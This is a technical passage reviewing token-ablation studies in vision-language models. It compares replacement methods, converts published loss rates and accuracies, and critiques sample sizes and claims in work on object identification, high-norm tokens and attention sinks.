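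Even with rescaling, the model still receives many copies of one vector side by side, six in the example or 42 with the larger buffer. Neighbouring tokens in a photograph are rarely identical, because even two patches of clear sky differ slightly in their pixels and in what the encoder has added from elsewhere in the image. So a block of copies might be unlike anything in the model's training data, even if $\bar v$ is unremarkable by itself. Without a buffer, the block also has roughly the shape of the object, which gives the model information about what was there.

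Zhang and colleagues test for an effect of this kind in their thought tokens by replacing every token in the sequence with a copy of the first one, which keeps the number and position of the tokens but removes the differences between them. The equivalent for visual tokens would be to fill a block of background with copies of one of its own tokens. If the model then failed to name a dog elsewhere in the picture, the sameness of the tokens would be causing some of the damage. Using a separate average for each of the 576 positions would be another way to reduce the problem, since neighbouring replacements would then differ a little.

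### What happens in classifiers when researchers fill the gap

Earlier work on image classifiers raised the worry that a replacement has effects of its own. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and recorded how the predictions changed. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer. ResNet-50 needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they had to fill the removed patches with something, but they could leave the tokens out of the transformer's input.

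When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches, ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly, even if they started with the least important parts of the picture. Many of the new predictions were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze", which are unrelated to the original photographs but reasonable labels for a picture full of black squares. The network had treated the black squares as part of the scene. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

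Filling the patches with the average colour of the whole dataset gave much the same result as black. This is a warning for mean ablation, because it shows that an average isn't neutral just because it is an average. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly tell what a blurred photograph showed, so some of the information remained. (*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, a 2025 paper on multimodal models, compares blurred, all-zero and noise images as baselines and uses blur by default.)

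The vision transformer did much better when Jain and colleagues left the tokens out. It mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class. Blacking out pixels for the same transformer worked better than it had for ResNet-50, but not as well as leaving out tokens.

One of their experiments closely resembles the removal test. They removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether a model still reported the same other objects. The transformer with missing tokens was more consistent than ResNet-50 with black pixels. A removal test on LLaVA could include the same measurement. If overwriting the dog's tokens also makes the model stop reporting the bench on the other side of the picture, the replacement has affected more than the model's recognition of the dog.

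### Deleting tokens and blocking attention

Those results seem to favour deleting an object's tokens over replacing them, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still recommends deletion for vision transformers on these grounds. But Jain and colleagues delete tokens before the encoder's self-attention, which is closer to erasing the object from the photograph. The removal test requires deleting them after the adapter.

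Deleting the tokens at that point creates a problem if the software renumbers the rest, because every token after the gap moves forward. In the worked example, the token just to the right of the object's lower row is number 274, in column 10. Deleting the six object tokens makes it number 268, which belongs to column 4. The entire lower half of the picture also moves six places. With the two-token buffer, it moves 42 places, or almost two rows. Jain and colleagues avoid this by letting the remaining tokens keep their original positions, and a researcher can do the same in a language model.

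*Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) gives a practical reason for deletion. Developers often drop some visual tokens to make multimodal models cheaper to run, so deleting a random share of them directly shows how much such compression reduces the model's performance. That reason applies to studies of compression. For the removal test, the advantage of deletion is that it introduces no unfamiliar vector into the model, provided that the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

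A related method, attention knockout, leaves the object's tokens in the sequence but stops other tokens from reading them. In a transformer, the weight with which token $r$ reads token $c$ comes from a score $s_{rc}$:

$$a_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{rj} + M_{rj})}.$$

The number $M_{rc}$ is normally zero for tokens that $r$ may read. Setting it to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to one. If a token's weight on the dog had been 0.3, its other weights would increase by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

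Blocking all other tokens from attending to the object's tokens in every layer gives the same answer as deleting the object's tokens while keeping the remaining tokens' original positions, because tokens can affect each other only through attention. But a researcher can also limit attention knockout to some layers, to find out when the model uses the object's tokens, or to some of the tokens that attend to them.

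However, restricting which tokens can attend to the object's tokens leaves other routes open. Schaumlöffel and colleagues block the tokens after the image, such as those of the question, from attending to the object's tokens, but later visual tokens still can. In the example, token 250 could take up information from token 249 and pass it to the question. If attention knockout has a small effect, the information may therefore have reached the question indirectly, which can't happen when the object's vectors have been overwritten before the first layer.

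### Zeros, noise and tokens from other images

Replacing a token with zeros is simple, gives the same result every time, and removes all information from the vector. But a zero vector is further from normal visual tokens than their average is, so by the reasoning of Neo and colleagues, it should disturb the model more than the average would.

Two comparisons from 2026 rank zeros and other replacements in opposite orders because the experiments had different purposes. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of a model, one with the image and one with all visual features set to zero. If a word is about as likely in both runs, the image contributes little to it, and their method makes the model less likely to use it. They also tried other replacements and scored the answers on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test. In LLaVA-1.5,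 zeros scored 3.55, a trained "null" vector 3.48, shuffled tokens 3.22 and random noise 3.15.

The gap between zeros and the trained vector is too small to mean much, since the benchmark has only 96 questions and a single GPT-based judge. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues chose zeros partly because they wanted the greatest possible contrast between the two runs. A removal test should take away the information about one object and disturb everything else as little as possible, so a replacement that maximizes the change in the model's behaviour is a bad choice.

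In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) wanted to save computation by skipping some of the processing of visual tokens, so they looked for a replacement that would leave the model's answers unchanged. In Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules for all visual tokens, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. They compared four replacements: the average output, zeros, random noise, and the output for a randomly chosen real visual token.

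Replacing tokens with the average preserved accuracy most consistently across the early layers. Zeros and noise caused larger drops straight away, especially on a set of science questions. A randomly chosen real token did about as well as the average in some layers, but its results varied with which token was drawn. Averages from as few as 25 examples gave a similar overall pattern to averages from 500, which suggests that a removal study doesn't need 50,000 images for a usable average.

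Chowdhury and colleagues found that averages disturb the model less than zeros or noise do, which indirectly supports the choice of mean ablation. But they replaced what each layer adds to a token and left the adapter's vector in place, so the model could still use some of the original visual information. Their comparison therefore doesn't show what a block of average vectors does at the language model's input.

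A researcher can avoid the unusual block by using tokens from another photograph. *MCD* (2026), a paper about training small multimodal models to imitate larger ones, describes a way to do this. For each visual token, it takes the replacement from the matching place in another image's grid. The token in row $h$ and column $w$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns has the relative position

$$\left(\frac{h+0.5}{H},\; \frac{w+0.5}{W}\right),$$

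so the method also works when the two grids differ in size. The sequence keeps its length, and the positions and attention mask stay the same.

Tokens from another photograph have realistic lengths and vary naturally from one to the next, but they also bring in that photograph's content. If it shows a cat at that place, the model may report a cat, and if it shows a second dog, the test is invalid. Even tokens of plain background contain some information about the rest of their scene, because the encoder has mixed it in. The researcher would have to repeat the test with many photographs, exclude those that contain the object, and average the results.

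The object-removed copy that the researchers already made for their filter would be a particularly good source of replacement tokens. It shows the same scene with plausible background where the object was, so its tokens from that area should fit their surroundings better than those of an unrelated photograph. All the other tokens would still come from the original picture. If the model lost about as many identifications with these replacements as with the average vector, the unusual block of average vectors would be very unlikely to have caused the losses. The comparisons by Jain, Zhao and Chowdhury and their colleagues don't settle this, because none of them replaced only one object's tokens at the language model's input and then asked the model to identify that object.

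## How far identification falls when the object's tokens are removed

After overwriting an object's tokens, researchers repeat the question and count how often the model still names the object. In Neo and colleagues' tests on small objects, LLaVA-1.5 lost 15% to 33% of its correct identifications, depending on the question. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested larger objects in COCO images, and each of their three models lost more than half. Also overwriting one ring of neighbouring tokens raised the losses to more than half in every test.

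The two teams measure the damage differently, so their published figures need converting before anyone can compare them.

### Loss rate and fall in accuracy

Neo and colleagues report a loss rate, the share of initially correct identifications that become wrong after the ablation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report accuracy before and after the ablation, and the fall in percentage points. The fall is usually smaller than the loss rate because it is a share of all objects, including those the model missed from the start, and because answers that change from wrong to right offset some of the losses.

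Suppose a model names 60 of 100 objects in the intact images. After the objects' tokens are removed, it still names 15 of those 60 and also names 5 that it had missed.

| | Named after | Not named after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named before | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not named before | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The loss rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Accuracy falls 40 points, from 60% to 20%. Dividing that fall by the starting accuracy gives 67%, which is closer to the loss rate but still too low because the 5 new correct answers offset some of the losses.

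Let $A_0$ be the accuracy before the removal, $A_1$ the accuracy after it, and $g$ the share of all objects whose answers change from wrong to right. The loss rate is then

$$L = \frac{A_0 - A_1 + g}{A_0}.$$

In the example, this is (0.60 − 0.20 + 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.75.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't publish $g$, but it must lie between zero and the smaller of two shares: $1 - A_0$, the objects that the model missed at first, and $A_1$, the objects that it names afterwards. The published accuracies therefore give a lowest and a highest possible loss rate. Setting $g = 0$ in the formula gives the lowest.

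The true value of $g$ is probably above zero. A model that lists the objects in a photograph can leave out one that it recognized, and almost any change to the input may lead it to name that object. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 7B, its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. On average over three shuffles, the model must therefore have named at least 97 objects, out of 2,248, that it had missed in the intact images.

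The two measures are equal in the study by Neo and colleagues because it counts only objects that the model identified at first. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and no answer can change from wrong to right.

### Small objects in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Phi

The table gives the loss rates Neo and colleagues published for removing the object's tokens and their neighbours. "Question" stands for the hand-picked images with questions such as "What is on the bed?". The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers.

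| Model and task | Object tokens alone (12.6) | With one ring (33.4) | With two rings (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, description | 33.3% | 71.8% | 76.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | 15.4% | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, question | 33.3% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| LLaVA-Phi, description | 47.5% | 82.9% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | 28.5% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| LLaVA-Phi, question | 41.5% | 96.2% | 100% |

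A higher percentage means more damage. In the caption of the original table, Neo and colleagues mistakenly write that a lower percentage indicates a greater impact. But the column headings read "Decrease", and elsewhere in the paper they define the measure as the percentage of correct identifications that become incorrect. If the caption were right, overwriting a few random tokens, which gives values near zero, would do the most harm, and their conclusion would be wrong.

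The paper's best-known figure also needs correction. Neo and colleagues write in the abstract that identification accuracy "drops by over 70%" after object-specific tokens are removed, but no result for the object's tokens alone shows a drop of even 50%. LLaVA-1.5's drop exceeds 70% only when the surrounding ring of tokens is also overwritten, and then only in descriptions and on the hand-picked questions. For its yes/no answers, the drop stays below 70% even with two rings. When the ring is included, most of the overwritten tokens are neighbours rather than the object's own.

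When only the tokens inside the object's outline were removed, LLaVA-1.5 kept two-thirds of its identifications in descriptions and 85% of them in yes/no answers. For objects this small, those tokens were usually not necessary. Also removing the first ring of tokens around the object more than doubled the loss in every row except LLaVA-Phi's descriptions, where the loss rose by three-quarters. Removing the second ring added 4 to 13 points to the loss.

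The yes/no question produced the smallest losses when only the object's tokens were missing. The model only has to confirm a name the question supplies, so a weak trace of the object may be enough for a "Yes". Overwriting the ring raised LLaVA-Phi's loss from 28% to 86%, so a general habit of answering "Yes" regardless of the image would not explain the whole pattern.

The losses with the ring were highest on the hand-picked questions, which may be partly due to the scoring. Neo and colleagues compared the model's next token after "It is a" before and after the ablation. If they required the same token both times, a change from "dog" to "puppy" or "small" would count as a lost identification even if the model still recognized the animal.

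### What a sample of about 39 images can show

LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers probably come from about 39 images, since the six percentages for object tokens and rings are all multiples of 1/39. The headline 71.79% is 28 out of 39.

A sample of 78 would also fit, but only if all six counts happened to be even. The 14 nonzero percentages for high-norm tokens and for tokens chosen by a gradient-based method are also multiples of 1/39, so all 20 counts would have to be even.

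The next table gives the number of lost identifications that each percentage implies, with a 95% interval for the underlying loss rate. The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions from small samples. Both the counts and the sample sizes are inferred from the published percentages.

| Model and task | Probable sample | Object tokens alone | With one ring | With two rings |
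|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, description | 39 | 13 (21–49%) | 28 (56–83%) | 30 (62–87%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | 39 | 6 (7–30%) | 20 (36–66%) | 25 (48–77%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, question | 90 | 30 (24–44%) | 78 (78–92%) | 83 (85–96%) |
| LLaVA-Phi, description | 1,140 | 541 (45–50%) | 945 (81–85%) | 1,021 (88–91%) |
| LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | 488 | 139 (25–33%) | 422 (83–89%) | 466 (93–97%) |
| LLaVA-Phi, question | 53 | 22 (29–55%) | 51 (87–99%) | 53 (93–100%) |

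The 71.79% for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 56% to 83%. The corresponding interval for LLaVA-Phi is only 4 points wide, so its results are better evidence for the size of the effect, even though the paper is mainly about LLaVA-1.5.

Neo and colleagues don't explain how they went from 4,318 images to 39. They may have run the more compute-intensive tests on a small subset. LLaVA-Phi's sample sizes suggest that they also filtered images separately for each task. A model falsely reports erased objects more often when it answers a yes/no question than when it has to name the object itself, so a yes/no filter would discard more images. LLaVA-Phi's yes/no sample is less than half the size of its description sample. But LLaVA-1.5 seems to have 39 images in both samples, and separate filters would be unlikely to leave the same number by chance.

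The 39 images are enough to show that the ring matters. In the descriptions, adding it raised the number of lost identifications from 13 to 28 of the same 39. These totals could reflect anything from 15 new losses and no recoveries to 26 new losses and 11 recoveries. Even the second split would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

The second ring added two lost descriptions in LLaVA-1.5, which could easily be chance. In LLaVA-Phi it added 76 out of 1,140, which is too many to be chance, regardless of how individual answers changed.

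### Larger objects in three models

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran the test on 2,248 larger objects and asked each model to list the objects in the image. The table shows how often the list included the target. For InternVL, the two token shares refer to the thumbnail and the tiles.

| Tokens overwritten | Share of LLaVA's tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Share of InternVL's tokens | InternVL-3.5 8B |
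|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 65.3% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Object | 8% | 19.4% | 31.4% | 13%, 10% | 33.2% |
| Object and one ring | 14% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23%, 14% | 23.7% |
| Object and two rings | 21% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 34%, 18% | 20.7% |

Overwriting the object's tokens lowered accuracy by 38.7 points in the smaller LLaVA, 33.9 in the larger one and 50.1 in InternVL, while overwriting an equally large share of random tokens lowered it by at most 1.5 points. With 2,248 objects, the margin of error for each accuracy is about 2 points, though it may be slightly larger because some objects share a photograph, so chance can't explain the drops from overwriting the object's tokens.

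InternVL's accuracy fell by the most points when the object's tokens were removed, but it also started highest and so could fall further. When compared by the lowest possible loss rate for each model, LLaVA-1.5 7B appears to depend most on those tokens.

| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 67% | 52% | 60% |
| Object and one ring | 81% | 77% | 72% |
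| Object and two rings | 82% | 81% | 75% |

The true rates are somewhat higher if some answers changed from wrong to right. For InternVL with only the object's tokens removed, the loss rate can't exceed 80%, because the model initially missed only about 17% of the objects. The accuracies of the two LLaVA models are consistent with loss rates as high as 100%, but a rate of 100% would mean that every correct answer after the removal was new. If new correct answers added 4.3 points to accuracy, the same as the net gain from shuffling, the loss rate for LLaVA-1.5 7B would be 74%.

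When only the object's tokens were removed, identification fell further than in Neo and colleagues' earlier study. LLaVA-1.5 lost at least 52% or 67% of its identifications, compared with 15% to 33% in the earlier study. The two studies agree much better when one ring of surrounding tokens was also removed, with losses of 51% to 87% in the earlier study and at least 77% to 81% in the later one.

Object size probably explains part of this difference. In the earlier study, a ring around an average selection has more tokens than the selection itself, so evidence that extends one token past the outline matters more there. But the studies also differ in outline quality, the form of the question and how the software made the photographs square. It is also unclear which of the two later LLaVA results is the right comparison, because Neo and colleagues call their model LLaVA 1.5 7B but list its language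 model as Vicuna 13B, which belongs to the larger version.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers could group the 2,248 objects by the number of tokens each one covers and report the loss rate for each group. If size is the main reason, the smallest objects should have loss rates close to the 33% that Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions.

In the later study, too, most of the additional drop in accuracy comes from removing the first ring. This lowers accuracy by a further 8 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 16 in the 13B version and 9 in InternVL. Removing the second ring as well lowers it by only 1 to 3 points more, to between 11% and 21%, although the second ring contains more tokens than the first.

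In InternVL, also removing a ring of tokens around the object matters mainly when it is done in both the thumbnail and the tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that adding the ring in only one of them reduced identification little further, because the other view still showed the object.

### The repetition on Pascal VOC

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from Pascal VOC, but published results only for removing the object's tokens without a ring. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest loss rates consistent with the accuracies.

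| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Possible loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.4% | 31.4% | 57–93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 83.0% | 54.8% | 34–55% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 97.1% | 52.9% | 45–48% |

They describe these results as consistent with those on COCO. Identification fell in both cases, and the falls of 28 to 44 points here are far larger than chance could produce. But two of the three models still named more than half of the objects after the removal, which none of them did on COCO. The difference is clearest for InternVL, whose loss rate must be between 45% and 48%, compared with at least 60% on COCO. The range is narrow because InternVL had missed only 3% of the objects at first, so new correct answers can hardly affect the calculation.

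Part of the reason may be that Pascal VOC has only 20 categories, while COCO has 80, and the prompt restricts the model to the dataset's own list. If a boat's tokens are removed but the harbour's remain, the model has fewer wrong names to choose from when the list has 20 entries. The objects may also differ in size, but the appendix gives no token shares for Pascal VOC. Without a result for the ring, it is unclear whether the answers that stayed correct depended on tokens just outside the outline, as many of those on COCO seem to have.

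LLaVA 13B lost a smaller share of its identifications than LLaVA 7B. On COCO, the possible ranges for these losses overlap, so new correct answers could account for the difference. On Pascal VOC, the ranges don't overlap, since the 7B model lost at least 57% and the 13B model at most 55%, but the gap is small enough that sampling error could matter. Both models use the same type of image encoder, so the difference probably comes from the language model, which may use the remaining evidence better or guess better from context.

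The sample for this repetition also seems smaller than the 1,957 objects that Schaumlöffel and colleagues report. Several of their percentages don't correspond to any whole number out of 1,957. An accuracy of 73.41%, for instance, would need 1,436.6 correctly identified objects. All six accuracies in the table fit 816 objects, and so do the three for tokens chosen by a gradient-based method. With 816 objects, the margin of error after the removal is 3 to 4 percentage points, which doesn't change any of the conclusions above.

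### Removing only the interior

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also overwrote only the object's inner tokens, leaving one or two rings of tokens at the edge of each selection intact.

| Tokens overwritten | Share of LLaVA's tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Share of InternVL's tokens | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 65.3% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Object without its outer two rings | 1% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 1%, 2% | 83.4% |
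| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3% | 65.5% | 4%, 5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 8% | 19.4% | 31.4% | 13%, 10% | 33.2% |

Overwriting the object's interior tokens lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points, the drop in LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the 13B version, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, or four objects. In InternVL, it fell by 1.5 points when the interior was removed from both views, 0.8 when it was removed from the tiles only, and 0.2 when it was removed from the thumbnail only. Removing the rest of the object as well lowered accuracy by another 34 to 49 points.

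One explanation is that the outermost tokens are enough for the model to identify the object. Another is that many of the objects are too small to have an interior, so the procedure overwrote few tokens or none. The effect of stripping one ring depends heavily on the size of the selection, as a few square selections show.

| Size of selection | Tokens | Overwritten after stripping one ring | Left intact |
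|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 25 | 24 |
| 12 by 12 | 144 | 100 | 44 |

The smallest objects that passed the size filter cover 0.4% of the photograph. In a 640 by 480 pixel picture, a square object that size is 35 pixels wide. After padding and resizing, it touches two or three tokens in each direction, so it has at most one interior token. The objects in the study by Neo and colleagues averaged 12.6 tokens, so most of them would have had almost no interior either. Stripping two rings leaves nothing unless the selection is at least five tokens wide and five high, so the row for that removal is weak evidence about small or medium-sized objects.

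However, a lack of interiors can't explain the whole result. In InternVL, removing the interior lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing the whole object lowered it by 50.1. If removing an interior did as much harm as removing the whole object, and accuracy hardly fell only because most objects had no interior, then only about 3% of the objects would have had one. But interiors made up 4% of the thumbnail's tokens on average over all objects, so the interiors of that 3% would have to be larger, on average, than the entire thumbnail. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the same reasoning gives 7% of the objects, with interiors that cover about 40% of the image on average. That is possible, but very unlikely for photographs of everyday scenes.

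If we assume, more realistically, that the interiors covered 12% of the thumbnail in the objects that had one, then a third of the objects had an interior, and InternVL lost about 4 points on those objects when it was removed. So the model usually still identifies an object of reasonable size when its interior is missing. These figures are net changes, though, so new correct answers may hide some additional losses.

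The interior tokens are therefore mostly unnecessary while the outer tokens are present, but this doesn't show that the outer tokens are special. In the 7-by-7 selection, the outer ring contains about half of the object's tokens. Perhaps any half would be enough, because the encoder has spread information about the object across all of them. The outer tokens also include some background, so they may carry information about both the object's edges and its surroundings.

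Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. The large fall after the whole object is removed supports this for most identifications in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL on COCO. The interior results don't establish where within the boundaries the information lies. Neither team reports the opposite removal, overwriting the outer ring and keeping the interior. If identification also fell only slightly in that test, the interior and the outer ring would each hold enough evidence on their own. If it fell as much as it does when the whole object is removed, the outer tokens would be necessary. To separate the effect of the tokens' position from the effect of their number, researchers would have to use objects with a large interior and also overwrite the same number of tokens scattered at random within each object.

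## What removing other tokens shows

Both teams also overwrote other tokens in the same images and asked their questions again, to check whether the losses depend on where the overwritten tokens are. They tried random tokens, high-norm tokens, and the tokens that a gradient-based method rated most important.

### Random tokens

Overwriting random tokens tests whether the number of missing tokens explains the drop in identifications. If it did, overwriting 40 tokens from anywhere in the image would reduce identifications about as much as overwriting the 33 tokens on and next to the object.

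Overwriting 40 random tokens had almost no effect in Neo and colleagues' tests. LLaVA-1.5 lost 2.4% of its identifications in descriptions, probably a single image, and none on the hand-picked questions or the yes/no question. With 250 random tokens overwritten, or 43% of the image, it lost 24% in descriptions, 17% on the hand-picked questions and still none on the yes/no question. LLaVA-Phi's losses with 250 tokens were similar, at 21%, 15% and 2%.

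Schaumlöffel and colleagues overwrote up to 48% of all tokens at random and averaged the results over three draws. At 48%, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 4.0 in the 13B version and 1.6 in InternVL.

Overwriting 48% of the image's tokens at random also removes about half of the object's tokens. An average object in the later study covers about 46 tokens in LLaVA, so about 22 would be overwritten and 24 would remain. The model could nearly always identify the object from the remaining half, together with half of the background. Since each random draw left a different half, the object's tokens must largely duplicate one another.

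This supports the idea that the models could identify objects without their interior because any large enough part of the object is enough. But removing tokens at random also leaves about half of the outer tokens intact, so it can't rule out that the models rely mostly on a few tokens at the edge.

Random removal rarely removes a whole object. If each token is overwritten with probability $p$, an object of $n$ tokens loses all of them with probability about $p^n$. When $p$ is 48%, that is 5% for an object of four tokens and less than 1 in 6,000 for an object of twelve.

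Small objects have fewer duplicate tokens, which may be why LLaVA-1.5 lost more identifications in the earlier study, where an average object kept only about seven of its 12.6 tokens. The two studies also use different measures, and the fall of 3.3 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B corresponds to a loss rate of at least 6%.

### High-norm tokens

If the high-norm hypothesis is correct, the language model relies mainly on a few background tokens, so overwriting those should impair identification at least as much as overwriting the object's tokens.

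Neo and colleagues removed tokens whose norm was more than two standard deviations from the mean, an average of 3.1 per image. LLaVA-1.5 then lost 5.1% of its identifications in descriptions, 3.3% on the hand-picked questions and none on the yes/no question. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed tokens using a similar threshold. No model's accuracy fell by more than 0.4 points, and LLaVA-1.5 7B's rose by 1.4 points.

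Removing the object's tokens is in some ways a better test of this hypothesis, because it leaves the high-norm tokens in the background untouched. The models still fail to identify many objects, so for those objects, those high-norm tokens weren't sufficient, whatever they contained.

High-norm tokens may still contribute something. When describing images, LLaVA-Phi lost 7.6% of its identifications without its high-norm tokens, compared with 3.7% without five random tokens and 8.5% without 40. With about 1,140 images, the gap between 7.6% and 3.7% is too large to be chance. The published average of 3.1 high-norm tokens is for LLaVA-1.5. If LLaVA-Phi has about as many, each one affects its descriptions far more than an ordinary token does.

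These removals don't settle how much the models use high-norm tokens, for two reasons. The first is that overwriting three tokens does little harm if the same information is also available elsewhere. InternVL could still identify objects well without their tokens in either one of its two views, but not without them in both. Similarly, a model could use high-norm tokens as a backup for some objects, and removing only those tokens would not reveal it. Neither team reports overwriting high-norm tokens and the object's tokens together.

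The other reason is that Neo and colleagues measured the norms after the adapter, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found the unusual tokens inside vision encoders. The adapter doesn't preserve norms, so a token with an unusually large norm before the adapter could have an ordinary one after it. A threshold of two standard deviations will also select a few tokens in almost any image, whether or not they have a special role.

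*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) measured token norms inside the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, most tokens had norms below 60, but typically three to five per image had norms above 100. That count is close to 3.1, which suggests that the two selections overlap but doesn't prove it.

To test what the high-norm tokens contain, Luo and colleagues also averaged each image's high-norm tokens and trained a linear classifier to name the object in the image from ten categories. With CLIP as the encoder, the classifier was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it used the average of five random ordinary tokens. The high-norm tokens contained almost no information about which quarter of the image the object was in, since 31.0% of the answers were correct and 25% would be expected by chance.

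High-norm tokens therefore often reveal what the object is. But five random tokens may all miss the object, so this comparison doesn't show that high-norm tokens are more informative than the object's own tokens. The classifier also shows only that the information is present, and the language model may not use it.

Luo and colleagues came closer to testing this. On 600 image-question pairs, they gave the language model either the high-norm tokens alone or all the others. The high-norm tokens alone worked well for general questions about simple images, but leaving them out improved answers to questions about local details in complex images. Identifying a small object among several is closer to the second kind of task, so these results fit the removal studies.

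Research on attention sinks seems to provide further evidence, but it concerns partly different tokens. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, stopped the text from reading the visual attention sinks, which lie mostly in the background, and the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it significantly. (That contrasts with the small losses from random removal in the two object studies, perhaps because the questions needed finer detail.)

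Kang and colleagues identified sinks by very large values at two fixed places in a token's vector inside the language model. Luo and colleagues found that the encoder's high-norm tokens have their large values at other places. The sinks that Kang and colleagues blocked may therefore not have included these tokens, which are the ones the hypothesis is about.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten newer models, seven of which had strong visual sinks. They changed the part of each sink that attracts attention but left the rest of its content in place. In the four strongly affected models where every layer can attend to the whole input, accuracy changed by at most three points. One of these was InternVL-3.5 8B, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested. Gemma-4 was an exception, because most of its layers attend to only a limited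 stretch of the input and incorporate the sinks' content.

Zhang and colleagues also found that sinks can be identified by their norm inside the language model in some model families but not in others, which is another reason not to choose tokens by norm alone. A better test of the hypothesis would be to select high-norm tokens inside the encoder and overwrite them after the adapter, both with and without the object's tokens.

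### Tokens chosen by gradients

Random tokens are an easy control to beat, because most of them have little to do with the question. Both teams therefore also used integrated gradients, a method that gives each token a score for its contribution to an answer. It starts from a neutral input $v^0$, moves in small steps to the real input $v$, and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each token along the way:

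$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (v_i - v_i^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{v_i} F\big(v^0+\alpha\,(v-v^0)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Neo and colleagues used the model's raw score for answering "Yes" to "Is there a [o] in the image?" as $F$, and approximated the integral with 50 steps. The token scores add up to $F(v) - F(v^0)$. They then overwrote the highest-scoring tokens, using the same ones for all three question forms.

The table shows the loss rates for similar numbers of tokens. "Question" again stands for the hand-picked images.

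| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | LLaVA-1.5, question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | LLaVA-Phi, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 by gradient | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 61.5% | 26.6% | 56.6% |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 60 by gradient | 59.0% | 48.7% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 41.0% | 69.8% |
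| Object and two rings (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 100% |

Removing the gradient-chosen tokens did far more damage than removing random ones, but less than removing the object's tokens and their neighbours. With only about 39 images, chance could partly explain the differences for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers, but not those for LLaVA-Phi. The LLaVA-Phi differences are largest on the yes/no question, even though Neo and colleagues computed the gradient scores for that question.

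Schaumlöffel and colleagues found an even larger gap. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. In the rows for a similar share, they overwrote 8% of the tokens in LLaVA and 16% in InternVL, slightly more than the object's share in each model.

| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 38.7 | 33.9 | 50.1 |
| Similar share by gradient | 14.2 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
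| Similar share at random | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 48% by gradient | 25.9 | 36.6 | 23.8 |
| 48% at random | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

In two of the three models, overwriting almost half of the image's tokens, chosen by gradient, lowered accuracy less than overwriting only the object's tokens. On Pascal VOC, overwriting the gradient-chosen tokens lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points, while overwriting the object's tokens lowered it by 28 to 44.

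The gap may be larger partly because Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Their selection could therefore include tokens that count against the right answer, and removing those would help the model. In InternVL, the selection may also have left much of the object intact in one of the two views.

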